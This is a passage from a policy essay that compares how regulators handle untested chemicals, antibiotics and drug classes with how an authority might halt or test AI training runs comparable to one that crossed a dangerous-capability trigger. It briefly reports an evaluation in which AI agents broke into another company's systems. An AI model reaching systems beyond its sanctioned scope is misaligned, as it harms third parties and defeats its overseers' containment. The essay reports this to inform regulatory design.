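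REACH uses tonnage as a threshold, as proposals to regulate AI use compute. Companies know the tonnage in advance and inspectors can check it, but it doesn't measure how toxic a substance is. A company that made 900 kilograms a year of something very toxic would escape registration, much as run D escapes a compute threshold. REACH partly closes this gap because the special list applies at any tonnage. An AI law could do the same by listing training methods that require proof of safety whatever the size of the run.

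REACH also lets a company fill gaps in its data with results from similar substances, a practice called read-across, if it can justify the similarity. B's developer could likewise use results from its smaller models to argue that B is safe. An authority that uses A's result to argue that B is dangerous is also relying on read-across, and it should have to justify the similarity just as carefully.

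American law has sometimes put the burden of proof on regulators. In its 1980 Benzene decision, for example, the Supreme Court required an agency to find a significant risk before tightening an exposure limit.

### Evidence about one antibiotic, used against another

European judges have ruled on a similar problem. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission to use four antibiotics in animal feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors used the same antibiotics to treat people. The Council feared that bacteria would become resistant in animals and pass that resistance to humans, though nobody had established how likely or how serious this was. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, asked the court to annul the ban, and the court ruled against both on 11 September 2002.

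In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, the court required more than suspicion but less than proof. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, and did not have to wait for anyone to be harmed, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day, the Court of First Instance said that the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the risk, even if they do not fully demonstrate it. The judges also ruled out a zero-risk standard, since nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm.

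Denmark banned virginiamycin in animal feed in January 1998, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that it posed no immediate risk to public health there. The court let the Council disagree with the committee, provided its reasons were at least as scientific as the committee's. Segnana thinks this is right, because scientists can describe an uncertain risk but have no democratic mandate to decide whether society should accept it. By the same reasoning, an authority could halt B even if its experts thought the danger unproven, but it would have to answer their arguments in detail.

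A Danish laboratory had warned that bacteria resistant to virginiamycin could also resist its chemical relatives, the streptogramins. Using virginiamycin in feed could therefore make related drugs that doctors might need later less effective. The court's president had relied on a similar link in 1999, when he refused to suspend the ban during the litigation. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he was concerned about the whole family of antibiotics that includes virginiamycin and bacitracin.

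*Alpharma* is closer to the problem of untested runs because the scientific committee had never given an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The Council relied partly on the committee's opinions about the other three banned antibiotics and partly on international and national reports about resistance, some of which named bacitracin zinc. The Court of First Instance accepted this, but said that an authority may act without an opinion on the product itself only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. The Council used the data from the committee's three opinions but rejected their conclusion that there was too little evidence of risk.

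This precedent gives some support for judging B by A's result, but less than it first seems to. Sweden had asked for a ban on eight antibiotics, and the Council banned four. All four were used in human medicine, which is why resistance to them would be dangerous to people. Compute is a much looser connection between A and B. For an equally strong case, an authority would need some reason to think that whatever gave A's model its capability is also present in B's run, such as similar training on finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a reason would justify halting B before C. Alaga and Schuett's expectation that similar models will have similar capabilities has no data behind it, and looks closer to conjecture than to the evidence about bacitracin zinc.

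The judges gave the Council wide discretion and looked only for manifest errors, without deciding whether the ban was the best choice. The cases therefore show what an authority may do, not what it ought to do. Judgment came almost four years after the Council adopted the ban. A developer whose training run was halted for that long could permanently lose its place in the market, so its right to rebut the presumption would mean little unless the halting scheme had its own fast procedure.

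The same court, by then renamed the General Court, was stricter about costs in 2018. It upheld restrictions on three insecticides that endangered bees but annulled those on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018). An authority that wants to halt B quickly would therefore be wise to make at least a rough estimate of the cost.

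### Provisional measures and the duty to keep looking

World trade law is stricter about time. The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires countries to have scientific evidence for their restrictions. As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a country act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided it relies on the pertinent information available. The country must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, holds that a country must meet all four of these conditions to use the exception.

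The European Commission notes that, in a dispute over growth hormones, the Appellate Body rejected the idea that a risk assessment must be quantitative and must establish a minimum degree of risk. A similar rule for AI would let an authority act against B without claiming to know that the probability of danger was 30%.

Article 5.7 puts the duty to investigate on the government that imposes the restriction. An authority that presumed B dangerous would have to test B's checkpoints, or at least try to, instead of waiting for the developer to prove B safe. The Commission thinks that how long a provisional measure can last depends on scientific progress, not a fixed date, but it would not accept tight budgets or political priorities as excuses for excessive delay. Evaluators can test a checkpoint much faster than biologists can study resistance in animals, so a reasonable period for a training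 run is probably weeks, not years.

A dispute between the United States and Japan shows how a testing requirement can fail. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan required exporters to show that their quarantine treatment worked on each variety of a fruit, even after they had shown that it worked on other varieties. In 1999 the WTO Appellate Body ruled against Japan, which had neither sought the additional information it needed nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable period.

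Japan's evidence about the tested varieties suggested safety, whereas A's result suggests danger, so the case for requiring a test of B is stronger than Japan's was. But if B and several similar runs passed good tests, the authority would have less and less reason to hold back each remaining run until it had passed its own test. A testing rule needs to take account of other models' passes as well as their failures.

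### Sunstein's objection and two replies

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that strong versions cannot guide anyone because they forbid every option, including precaution itself. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that demands more evidence about new drugs keeps some harmful ones off the market but also delays good ones that sick people need. Sunstein thinks strong versions seem to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

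The same problem arises with run B. Continuing it may produce a model that helps attackers break into computer systems. Stopping it may delay a model that could have found and fixed the flaws before attackers exploited them, or may let a developer with worse security take the lead. Letting B run only as far as its next checkpoint still creates weights that someone might steal. The Wingspread burden does not help, because the authority, as the proponent of the halt, would have to prove that the halt was safe, and nobody could prove that any of these options was safe.

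In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner interprets precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considers such caution reasonable only under three conditions adapted from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable outcomes. He also counts only realistic outcomes, so neither side can settle the matter by citing a far-fetched one.

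B meets the condition about probabilities reasonably well, since the 30% in the example is only an assumption. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on how long the halt lasts. A month's pause sacrifices little, but a halt of several years could delay the cures that Fist and Khan worry about, and few people would call those unimportant. Whether it meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes depends on who else has to stop. If a careless competitor outside the authority's reach could take the lead, the worst outcome of halting B might be as bad as that of letting it continue, and maximin would no longer favour the halt. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a short pause that covers every serious competitor much more strongly than a long one that covers only some.

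In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein by asking for more precise versions of the principle. Each version should specify how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and which precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. The Commission uses "consistency" differently, to compare a measure with those taken elsewhere.

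Suppose the authority's version of the precautionary principle is to prevent any catastrophe that nobody can rule out. Nobody can rule out that B will cause one, or that halting B will, by helping a careless competitor. The principle then requires both halting B and not halting it, so it cannot justify the halt. The authority could instead act only when a test has shown that a closely similar system can do the dangerous thing. A's result meets that standard for B. Vague fears about competitors do not meet a comparable standard, but solid evidence about a particular developer that is outside the halt and has poor security might. The authority would then have to change its plan, perhaps by bringing that developer into the halt. Pausing B for a test would be more efficient than stopping it indefinitely, provided the test was accurate enough to be worth running.

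Both replies stop the precautionary principle from ruling out every option in a case like B's, but they do it by relying on evidence again. Someone has to decide which outcomes are realistic, or how much evidence is enough, and either decision involves a rough judgement about probability, so an authority that invokes the principle still faces the problem of estimating p. Sunstein's position is fairly close to this, since he accepts a narrow principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the authority also considers the downsides of the precaution.

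### Critics of catastrophe-based reasoning

Some critics think most AI catastrophe scenarios are too unrealistic to justify much. Two writers who have spent much of their careers challenging apocalyptic claims in environmental politics take this view in a Breakthrough Journal essay. They accept that governments and criminals could use AI to do terrible damage, but they object that people jump from alarming test results to imminent disaster without examining the steps in between. They also argue that human extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety.

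The two writers emphasize the conditions under which the incidents happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The writers point out that OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets, confined them poorly, and deliberately switched off its usual safeguards. They say that every high-profile incident has involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and they compare these tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find its faults.

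This is a fair warning against treating such incidents as evidence about products with their safeguards on. It is less reassuring about untested runs, because models still in training may not have those safeguards. The Hugging Face agents also reached systems outside the test, so outsiders have reason to care how a model behaves during development, even if the finished product will be safe.

The writers make a better point about remedies. In their experience, the plausible interventions are usually more readily available and less sweeping than either side in a debate about catastrophe expects. The Commission likewise wants authorities to consider less restrictive measures that would give equivalent protection. Before halting B, an authority should therefore ask whether its developer could isolate the run, protect the weights and test the model before release. If the developer can reliably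 contain a model that has the dangerous capability, these measures may protect the public about as well as a halt and cost much less. If the developer cannot contain it, testing before release would be too late because the danger begins during training.

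## How drug regulators treat untested members of a drug class

When one drug turns out to cause harm, regulators have to decide what to do about similar drugs that nobody has tested for the same harm. Patients may already be taking those drugs, so waiting for proof could hurt them, but so could taking away a medicine they need. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sometimes stopped other companies' trials and sometimes left their products alone. Researchers later tested many of these drugs, so we can check whether the FDA guessed right, which nobody can yet do for AI training runs.

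### What makes drugs a class

A class effect is a benefit or harm that people attribute to every drug in a group based on evidence from only some of them. How much to trust a claimed class effect depends on what the drugs have in common. They may have similar molecules (shared structure). They may act on the same target in the body, even if their molecules differ (shared mechanism). Or they may have the same effect on patients, such as lowering blood sugar, perhaps through unrelated mechanisms (shared clinical outcome).

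If a harm comes from blocking a particular target, every drug that blocks the target will probably cause it, but if the harm comes from the way the liver breaks down one molecule, other drugs with the same target may not cause it. A shared outcome is the weakest basis for inferring that two drugs share a harm. Insulin and metformin both lower blood sugar, but insulin can easily lower it too far and metformin on its own rarely does.

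In JAMA in 1999, McAlister, Laupacis, Wells and Sackett gave doctors criteria for judging class effects. In their ranking, the best evidence is a randomised trial that compares the drugs directly on outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Randomised trials that compare the drugs directly but only on indirect measures, such as cholesterol, are weaker, as are comparisons between separate placebo-controlled trials of each drug. Non-randomised studies are the weakest evidence. Every level requires data on both drugs, so the ranking cannot be used to establish that a completely untested drug shares an effect. In Circulation in 2003, Furberg and Psaty objected to extending proof of benefit to untested members of a class at all.

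Their objection is stronger for benefits than for harms. The FDA would not approve a new arthritis drug just because a similar one worked, but it may add a warning to a drug because a similar one caused heart attacks. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of errors, since an unnecessary warning does patients some harm, but usually less than a missing one.

### The hold on three companies' painkillers

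Nerve growth factor (NGF) is a protein that helps nerves survive and also makes them more sensitive to pain. By 2010 three companies were testing antibodies that block it. According to the FDA's *Background Materials* (2012), a briefing for its outside advisers, Pfizer's tanezumab was in phase 3, the large trials that precede an application for approval. Janssen's fulranumab and Regeneron's REGN475 were in phase 2.

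In April 2010 the FDA learned that some osteoarthritis patients taking tanezumab had needed joint replacements after bone in the joint died. Some of the damage was in joints the trial was not studying, and no cases were reported in patients on placebo or a comparison drug. In June the FDA stopped tanezumab's trials in osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain, but not other companies' trials of drugs in the same class. In December Janssen reported a case of bone death in the hip of a patient who had taken fulranumab for back pain and had no known history of osteoarthritis. By the end of January 2011 the FDA believed that the damage was a class effect and had placed all three drugs on clinical hold, which is an order not to start or continue trials.

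This is the closest parallel to stopping run B because of run A's result. The FDA's account mentions no REGN475 cases before the hold, so Regeneron had to stop because of cases involving two other companies' drugs.

In June, the only cases involved tanezumab, so the cause could have been something peculiar to that antibody. By December, a different company's antibody against the same target seemed to have had the same effect, which made the target a much more likely explanation. An AI authority following this pattern would halt B only after a second, independently trained model had crossed the trigger as well as A's. The FDA could wait six months because the people at risk were a known group of trial participants under medical supervision.

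The hold also exempted studies in terminal cancer patients with severe pain from tumours in their bones, because the benefit might outweigh the risk for them. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the FDA lifted its hold on a fulranumab trial for cancer pain the following summer, while the osteoarthritis studies stayed on hold.

Under its regulations, the FDA can place a hold on a trial that would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk. The company must answer the agency's objections before it can resume. The FDA has to reply to a complete answer within 30 days, but it may still refuse to lift the hold. This works much like the presumption rule, in that the authority needs a reason to stop the trial, and the company must then supply any evidence for lifting the hold.

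Janssen and Pfizer replied in June and July 2011. Each had asked independent experts to classify the joint replacements in its trials using rules written in advance. The FDA also arranged two reviews of its own, covering almost 500 cases. *Background Package Addendum* (Hertz and Fields, 2012) summarised these reviews for the advisers.

Joan Bathon, a rheumatologist at Columbia University, led one of these reviews without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Her team looked for severe bone loss or deformity that ordinary osteoarthritis would not explain. Among the patients it could classify, the team strongly suspected such damage in 59 of the 177 who had taken tanezumab (33%), 13 of the 64 on fulranumab (20%), one of the four on REGN475, and 6 of the 40 on placebo (15%). Because these patients already had a joint problem, the percentages don't measure the chance that a patient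 taking one of the drugs would develop one.

Only tanezumab differed significantly from placebo in this analysis. When Bathon used the companies' own classifications instead, fulranumab did too. Four patients were too few to tell either way about REGN475, so it was still effectively untested more than a year into the hold. Hertz and Fields still concluded that the group appeared to have a safety signal, partly because some of the damage occurred in patients with no history of osteoarthritis.

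The FDA's *Arthritis Advisory Committee Notice of Meeting* (2012) announced that its advisers would consider whether the joint damage was a signal for the whole class and whether development should continue. The advisers met on 12 March 2012, about six months later than planned. The companies had asked for more time to analyse their results, according to Healio (2012).

By then the companies accepted that the danger was real, but they argued that most of it came from taking the antibodies with common anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs), and that they could reduce it. Pfizer proposed to exclude long-term NSAID users, drop the highest dose for osteoarthritis, X-ray patients' knees and hips beforehand, and set rules for stopping a trial. BioCentury's *Fulranumab regulatory update* reports that the advisers voted 21–0 to let development for osteoarthritis continue if the trials excluded NSAIDs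 and added safeguards. They voted 20–1 for studies of conditions that had no effective painkiller. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had argued that further trials would be unethical because the FDA could not conceivably approve such drugs for long-term treatment of chronic pain.

The companies therefore had to show that they could study a harmful drug with acceptable safety, and they restarted without showing that their drugs were harmless. B's developer might do something similar by accepting that its model probably has the dangerous capability and showing that nobody can steal the model or release it. This evidence would not count under a rule that accepts only a passed capability test.

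The class inference held up fairly well. In later trials, Regeneron's antibody, by then called fasinumab, also damaged joints, and did more damage at higher doses. Public Citizen's prediction was also fairly accurate. Another hold, imposed because of nervous system changes in animals, delayed Pfizer until 2015. Pfizer then ran three more tanezumab studies. Healio's *FDA panel rejects Pfizer's tanezumab for osteoarthritis pain over risk-benefit doubts* (2021) describes how the FDA's advisers decided against the drug in March 2021. Pfizer abandoned it later that year.

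### A warning for two arthritis drugs without their own trials

Tofacitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, blocks Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that pass on inflammatory signals inside cells. When the FDA approved tofacitinib in 2012, it required Pfizer to run a safety trial comparing the pill with TNF blockers, an older type of arthritis drug.

The trial enrolled 4,362 patients aged 50 or over who had at least one risk factor for heart disease. Its two equal aims were to look for cardiovascular events (heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease) and to look for cancer. Pfizer had to rule out an increase of 80% or more in either, compared with TNF blockers. This meant that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for the hazard ratio had to be below 1.8. A hazard ratio of 1 means that events occur at the same rate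 in both groups.

The FDA (2021) reported on 1 September that Pfizer had missed both targets. The hazard ratio was 1.33 for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths (interval 0.91 to 1.94) and 1.48 for cancer (1.04 to 2.09). The cardiovascular interval includes 1, so missing that target did not prove that tofacitinib causes heart attacks. *Long-Term Cardiovascular, Thromboembolic, and Malignancy Safety of Janus Kinase (JAK) Inhibitors* also distinguishes failing to rule out a risk from demonstrating one. The FDA nonetheless concluded from the trial as a whole that tofacitinib increased the risk of serious heart problems, cancer, blood clots and death.

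The FDA extended its conclusion about tofacitinib to two other JAK inhibitors, baricitinib and upadacitinib. It acknowledged that nobody had studied them in a similar trial, but said they might have similar risks because they shared tofacitinib's mechanism. It required all three drugs to carry its most prominent warning and limited their use to patients for whom TNF blockers had failed or caused intolerable side effects. The rheumatologist Eric Ruderman explained in the Arthritis Foundation's *FDA Strengthens Warnings for Xeljanz, Olumiant and Rinvoq* that the agency had no such data for the other two drugs, but also did not know that they lacked the problem.

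Two other JAK inhibitors, ruxolitinib and fedratinib, which doctors use for blood disorders, were not part of this change. The FDA therefore defined the group by both mechanism and use. A patient with a serious blood disorder may reasonably accept a risk that an arthritis patient who has several other treatment options should avoid.

The makers of the untested drugs could not avoid the warning by arguing that the evidence was about another company's product. To remove it, they would need their own evidence, which takes years to collect. But their drugs stayed on sale, so a mistaken warning would have done much less harm than a mistaken ban.

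Results for baricitinib arrived in June 2026, almost five years after the warning. The FDA had required two trials, which together enrolled 3,640 patients at increased risk of blood clots. Rheum Live's *Baricitinib Misses VTE Noninferiority vs TNFi in High-Risk RA* (2026) gives a hazard ratio of 1.61 for vein clots (0.97 to 2.66), so the trials did not rule out an 80% increase. The ratio was 1.06 (0.64 to 1.76) for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and 1.27 (0.85 to 1.89) for cancer. *Increased VTE Risk with Baricitinib* (Cush, 2026) reports that the organisers ended the trials after 82 of a planned 123 clots because more clots would not have changed the result.

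Rheumatology Republic's *JAKi safety rethink after critical baricitinib study* presents these results as confirming the clot risk but differing from tofacitinib's on heart disease and cancer. The contrast on heart disease is weaker than it sounds, because baricitinib's interval of 0.64 to 1.76 comfortably includes tofacitinib's estimate of 1.33. Trials of this size cannot show whether baricitinib is safer for the heart or the two drugs carry the same modest risk.

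Other evidence is similarly mixed. *Risk of Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events and Venous Thromboembolism with JAK Inhibitors* pooled 23 studies and found no clear difference between JAK inhibitors and TNF blockers in the risk of heart disease or clots. Garrett (2026), in *JAKi linked with substantially increased VTE risk in RA*, describes Swedish data on more than 25,000 patients in which JAK inhibitors carried nearly twice the clot risk of TNF blockers. That would mean about one extra clot for every 250 patients treated for a year. Radić, Bečić and colleagues (2026), in *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events*, reviewed studies published before the baricitinib results and found no consistent sign of a heart risk across the class. They note that the drugs block different Janus kinases to different degrees, so a shared mechanism makes a shared risk plausible but does not prove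 it.

The extension to baricitinib therefore looks right for clots, on the balance of the evidence, but unproven for heart disease. A regulator that had treated these harms as one would have learned less from the trials. An AI authority should also assess each harm separately. If A's model crosses a trigger for cyberattacks, that is a reason to check B's model for the same capability, but it is much weaker evidence that B's model could help someone build a biological weapon.

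### New diabetes drugs after rosiglitazone

In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The FDA had approved rosiglitazone, like other diabetes drugs, mainly because it lowered blood sugar. In December 2008 the agency issued guidance asking makers of all new type 2 diabetes drugs, whatever their mechanism, to rule out an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk.

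To get a drug approved under the guidance, a company had to rule out an 80% increase in risk. If it had not also ruled out a 30% increase, it had to do so in a further trial after the drug went on sale. The stricter threshold required far more data. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial with two equal groups needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths to have a 90% chance of ruling out an 80% increase, and about 611 to have the same chance of ruling out a 30% increase.

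Companies had to enrol thousands of patients and follow them for years to see that many events. Five of the best-known trials, of saxagliptin, alogliptin, sitagliptin, empagliflozin and liraglutide, together included nearly 53,000 patients. None showed an overall increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. In the empagliflozin trial, 3.7% of patients on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. But in the saxagliptin trial, 3.5% of patients on the drug went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo, a harm that the guidance had not been written to catch.

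In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement, after the required trials had not found the kind of risk that had prompted them. The new draft asked for broader safety data, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure and enough older patients and patients with kidney or heart disease. The FDA had restricted rosiglitazone itself in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after an independent re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the higher risk of heart attacks.

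Of the drug cases, this one is closest to the testing rule. The FDA required a particular result from each company, even when there was evidence that its drug worked differently from rosiglitazone. The prediction that new diabetes drugs would damage the heart failed, which is unsurprising because the drugs shared little except their purpose. The trials were still useful because they revealed large benefits and an unexpected harm. But the FDA took more than a decade to relax the requirement, even though its original justification had largely disappeared. An AI testing rule could also outlast its justification unless someone has to renew it.

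### Asthma inhalers and the wrong comparison

Long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) relax the muscles around the airways. In a trial of one of them, salmeterol, 26,355 people with asthma added either the drug or a placebo to their usual treatment for 28 weeks. Thirteen people on salmeterol died of asthma, compared with three on placebo. The manufacturer stopped the trial early, in 2003, and the FDA required a boxed warning. The FDA later extended the warning to formoterol, another LABA. The warning also covered inhalers that combined a LABA with a steroid.

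One explanation for the deaths was that a LABA used alone can relieve symptoms while the underlying inflammation gets worse. If so, a combination inhaler might be safe, because the steroid treats the inflammation. In 2011 the FDA required the manufacturers to run five trials comparing the combination with the steroid alone. The trials were to enroll 53,000 patients, including 6,200 children. One trial ended early when its sponsor stopped selling the product. The other four, with more than 41,000 patients, showed no significant increase in serious asthma events from adding the LABA.

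In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combination inhalers but kept it on LABAs sold alone for asthma. The removal came 14 years after the first warning and more than six years after the FDA asked for the trials, and the companies had paid to show that the combinations were safe. The FDA also removed the warning from a combination containing vilanterol, a LABA that none of the four trials had tested. It was willing to infer safety as well as harm from a drug's class, which Japan had refused to do with untested varieties of fruit.

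The mechanism was the same in every inhaler, but the original inference failed for the combinations because many participants in the first trial, unlike patients using the combinations, were not taking a steroid. A's crossing could similarly mislead an authority if A had trained its model with unusual tools, or tested it without protections that B's developer has built into its run.

### Two drugs that left the market alone

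The FDA did not always apply a finding of harm from one drug to the rest of its class. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, in August 2001, but the other statins stayed on sale. The FDA had received reports of 31 American deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, among people taking cerivastatin.

All statins can damage muscle, so this was a class effect in the ordinary sense, but cerivastatin caused the damage much more often. Graham and colleagues later estimated, in JAMA in 2004, that the rate of hospital admission for rhabdomyolysis was 5.34 per 10,000 patient-years for cerivastatin taken alone, compared with an average of 0.44 for three other statins. Those three had been in use for years, and large trials had shown that they prevented heart attacks, so nobody had to presume anything about them. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin within a few years of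 its launch in the late 1990s, and leaving the other statins on sale was clearly correct.

Rofecoxib was a harder case. It was a COX-2 inhibitor, one of a class of painkillers designed to be gentler on the stomach than older NSAIDs. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial of 2,586 people in which 46 on the drug and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events. By December, a trial of celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, had also shown more cardiovascular events on the drug than on placebo, especially at higher doses.

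In April 2005 the FDA let Pfizer keep selling celecoxib with a boxed warning but asked it to withdraw valdecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, partly because of serious skin reactions. The FDA also extended cardiovascular warnings to older prescription NSAIDs such as ibuprofen. Pfizer then compared celecoxib at moderate doses with ibuprofen and naproxen in a trial of 24,081 patients, published in 2016. Heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths occurred in 2.3% of patients on celecoxib, 2.7% on ibuprofen and 2.5% on naproxen.

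This result took 11 years to obtain. It supported the decision to leave celecoxib on sale but did not show that the drug was harmless, because the trial had no placebo group and more than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the end.

### How far regulators generalise

| Case | What the drugs shared | What happened to the others | Did the inference hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
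| Anti-NGF antibodies | The same target | Trials stopped, with an exception for cancer pain | Yes, for joint damage |
| JAK inhibitors | A similar mechanism | Stayed on sale with a warning and restrictions | Probably for clots, unclear for heart disease |
| Diabetes drugs | Mostly just their purpose | New drugs needed cardiovascular evidence | No |
| LABAs with a steroid | The same mechanism, used differently | Stayed on sale with a warning | No |
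| Statins | The same mechanism | Stayed on sale | The same kind of harm, but much rarer |
| COX-2 inhibitors | A similar mechanism | Celecoxib stayed on sale with a warning | Partly, and dose mattered |

The FDA has not published a formula that explains these decisions. Six well-known cases fit a working rule, but they are too few to prove it. The FDA acts more strongly against untested drugs in a class when the drugs share a plausible mechanism for the harm, when the harm is severe and irreversible, and when patients have good alternatives. How long and how expensive a direct test would be also matters.

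The first three factors are all strong for anti-NGF antibodies. The drugs all blocked the same protein, destroyed joints do not grow back, and most osteoarthritis patients could take something else. The exception for cancer covered patients who had no alternatives left. Arthritis patients also had alternatives to JAK inhibitors, but JAK inhibitors were approved drugs that were already helping people, and a definitive trial would take years. A warning with restrictions could reduce the harm in the meantime.

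These factors correspond quite closely to the quantities in the earlier formula. A shared mechanism raises p, the probability that the untested product is dangerous. Severity raises M, the loss from missing a danger. Good alternatives lower H, the loss from a wrongful halt, and a slow or expensive test raises the loss from pausing to test. The FDA's decisions can resemble the formula's result even if the agency has not calculated any of these quantities.

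The working rule also shows why the choice of precaution matters as much as the strength of the inference. The FDA had weak evidence that baricitinib would harm the heart, and it only changed the drug's label and narrowed its use. It had more evidence when it stopped REGN475. An authority overseeing run B could likewise act on weaker evidence if it could order tighter security or limit who may use the model, instead of only halting the run or ignoring it.

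### Where training runs differ from drugs

Similar compute is more like a similar dose than a shared biological mechanism. More compute usually makes a model more capable, much as a higher dose usually makes a drug's effects stronger, but the dose does not determine what those effects are. According to Hertz and Fields, one of the FDA's reviewers thought that higher doses of the anti-NGF antibodies made the joint damage more likely. She could not have learned about that risk from a high dose of an unrelated painkiller. By this standard, A's result is poor evidence about C, which used the same compute but a different training method.

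This difference favours a looser rule for AI, or at least one that covers fewer runs, such as those that share whatever gave A's model its capability. But even this narrower rule would be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. The anti-NGF companies knew exactly which protein their antibodies blocked, whereas A's developer may not know which part of the training made its model dangerous, so an authority could easily define the group by the wrong feature.

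The dose findings for tofacitinib are also a reason not to ignore run D. In early results from the trial, clots and deaths were more common only at the higher dose, but in the final results the FDA found the increase at both doses. If the agency had set a safe dose from the early data, it would have set it too high. A compute threshold set just below the first model to cross has the same weakness, because one crossing does not show that less compute would have been too little.

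A drug trial limits harm in ways that a training run may not. Participants have agreed to take part, doctors monitor them, and the number who can be injured before someone notices is roughly the number enrolled. The FDA reviewed hundreds of damaged joints before its advisers decided what to do about anti-NGF drugs. No one should wait for hundreds of cases of stolen cyberattack models before deciding how to respond. OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems during an evaluation, so the risk to people who never agreed to take part is more than theoretical. These differences favour a stricter rule for AI, particularly if the developer cannot contain the run, and weaken the case for copying the FDA's six-month wait for a second drug.

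AI models can be tested faster than drugs, which supports stricter testing requirements and shorter halts. Baricitinib's makers needed years of follow-up because clots and heart attacks take time to happen. An evaluator can copy a checkpoint and give it thousands of tasks at once, without injuring anyone if the test is properly isolated. When a test takes weeks, an authority has much less excuse for relying on a run's resemblance to others, and a developer has much less reason to object to testing. The authority also has less excuse for keeping a run stopped for 14 months, roughly the time the anti-NGF companies waited between the class-wide hold and the advisers' vote.

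Patients can keep using other treatments when the FDA puts a drug on hold, and AI users can keep using existing models while B is halted, so a wrongful halt does less harm. But the FDA controls access to the American market, so a company that ignores a hold cannot easily sell the drug there. An AI developer outside the authority's reach may be able to keep training its own model and sell access to it to B's customers.

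Finally, a model changes during training. A checkpoint from halfway through a run is a different model from the finished one, so a pass applies only to the checkpoint that passed. Tanezumab, by contrast, was the same molecule in phase 2 and phase 3, so what doctors learned in one trial still applied in the next, allowing for differences in dose and patients. If B's model lacks the capability in March and its developer trains it for another two months, the authority needs a new result in May.

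## Presuming that runs of comparable scale are dangerous

The presumption rule halts comparable runs until their developers show that the runs are safe. The rule leaves many details open, and depending on how a drafter fills them in, it could be a brief inconvenience or close to a ban.

### What the authority proves and what it presumes

The authority must first establish that some model has crossed the trigger and that the run in question is comparable in scale. It then presumes that the run's model would cross the trigger too. For a half-finished run, this is a forecast, since B's latest checkpoint may be harmless and the authority may be claiming only that the finished model will not be. Nobody can say in advance when the capability will appear, so the authority cannot in practice let B train until just before that point, even though a thief would gain little from a harmless checkpoint.

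The rule must also specify who may rebut the presumption, with what evidence and by when, and whether training stops while the authority considers the rebuttal. If training stops, the authority has no particular reason to hurry, but if it continues, the developer benefits from delay and may finish the model before the authority decides.

### The European presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The closest rule in force is in the EU's AI Act. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, such a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Training the model in the earlier compute example would take 12 times that amount.

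The EU presumption can begin before training does. *Article 52*, the official text from the European Commission, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold or after it learns that the model will. An explanatory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says developers can know this early because they allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training stage, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

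The EU presumption imposes duties on the developer but does not stop the run. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these duties as risk assessment and mitigation (including model evaluations), cybersecurity, and serious incident reporting. A separate article lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power applies to models on the market. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training stage, so B's developer would have to protect the weights during training. Protecting the weights, if it works, is a reasonable alternative to halting a run that is only possibly dangerous.

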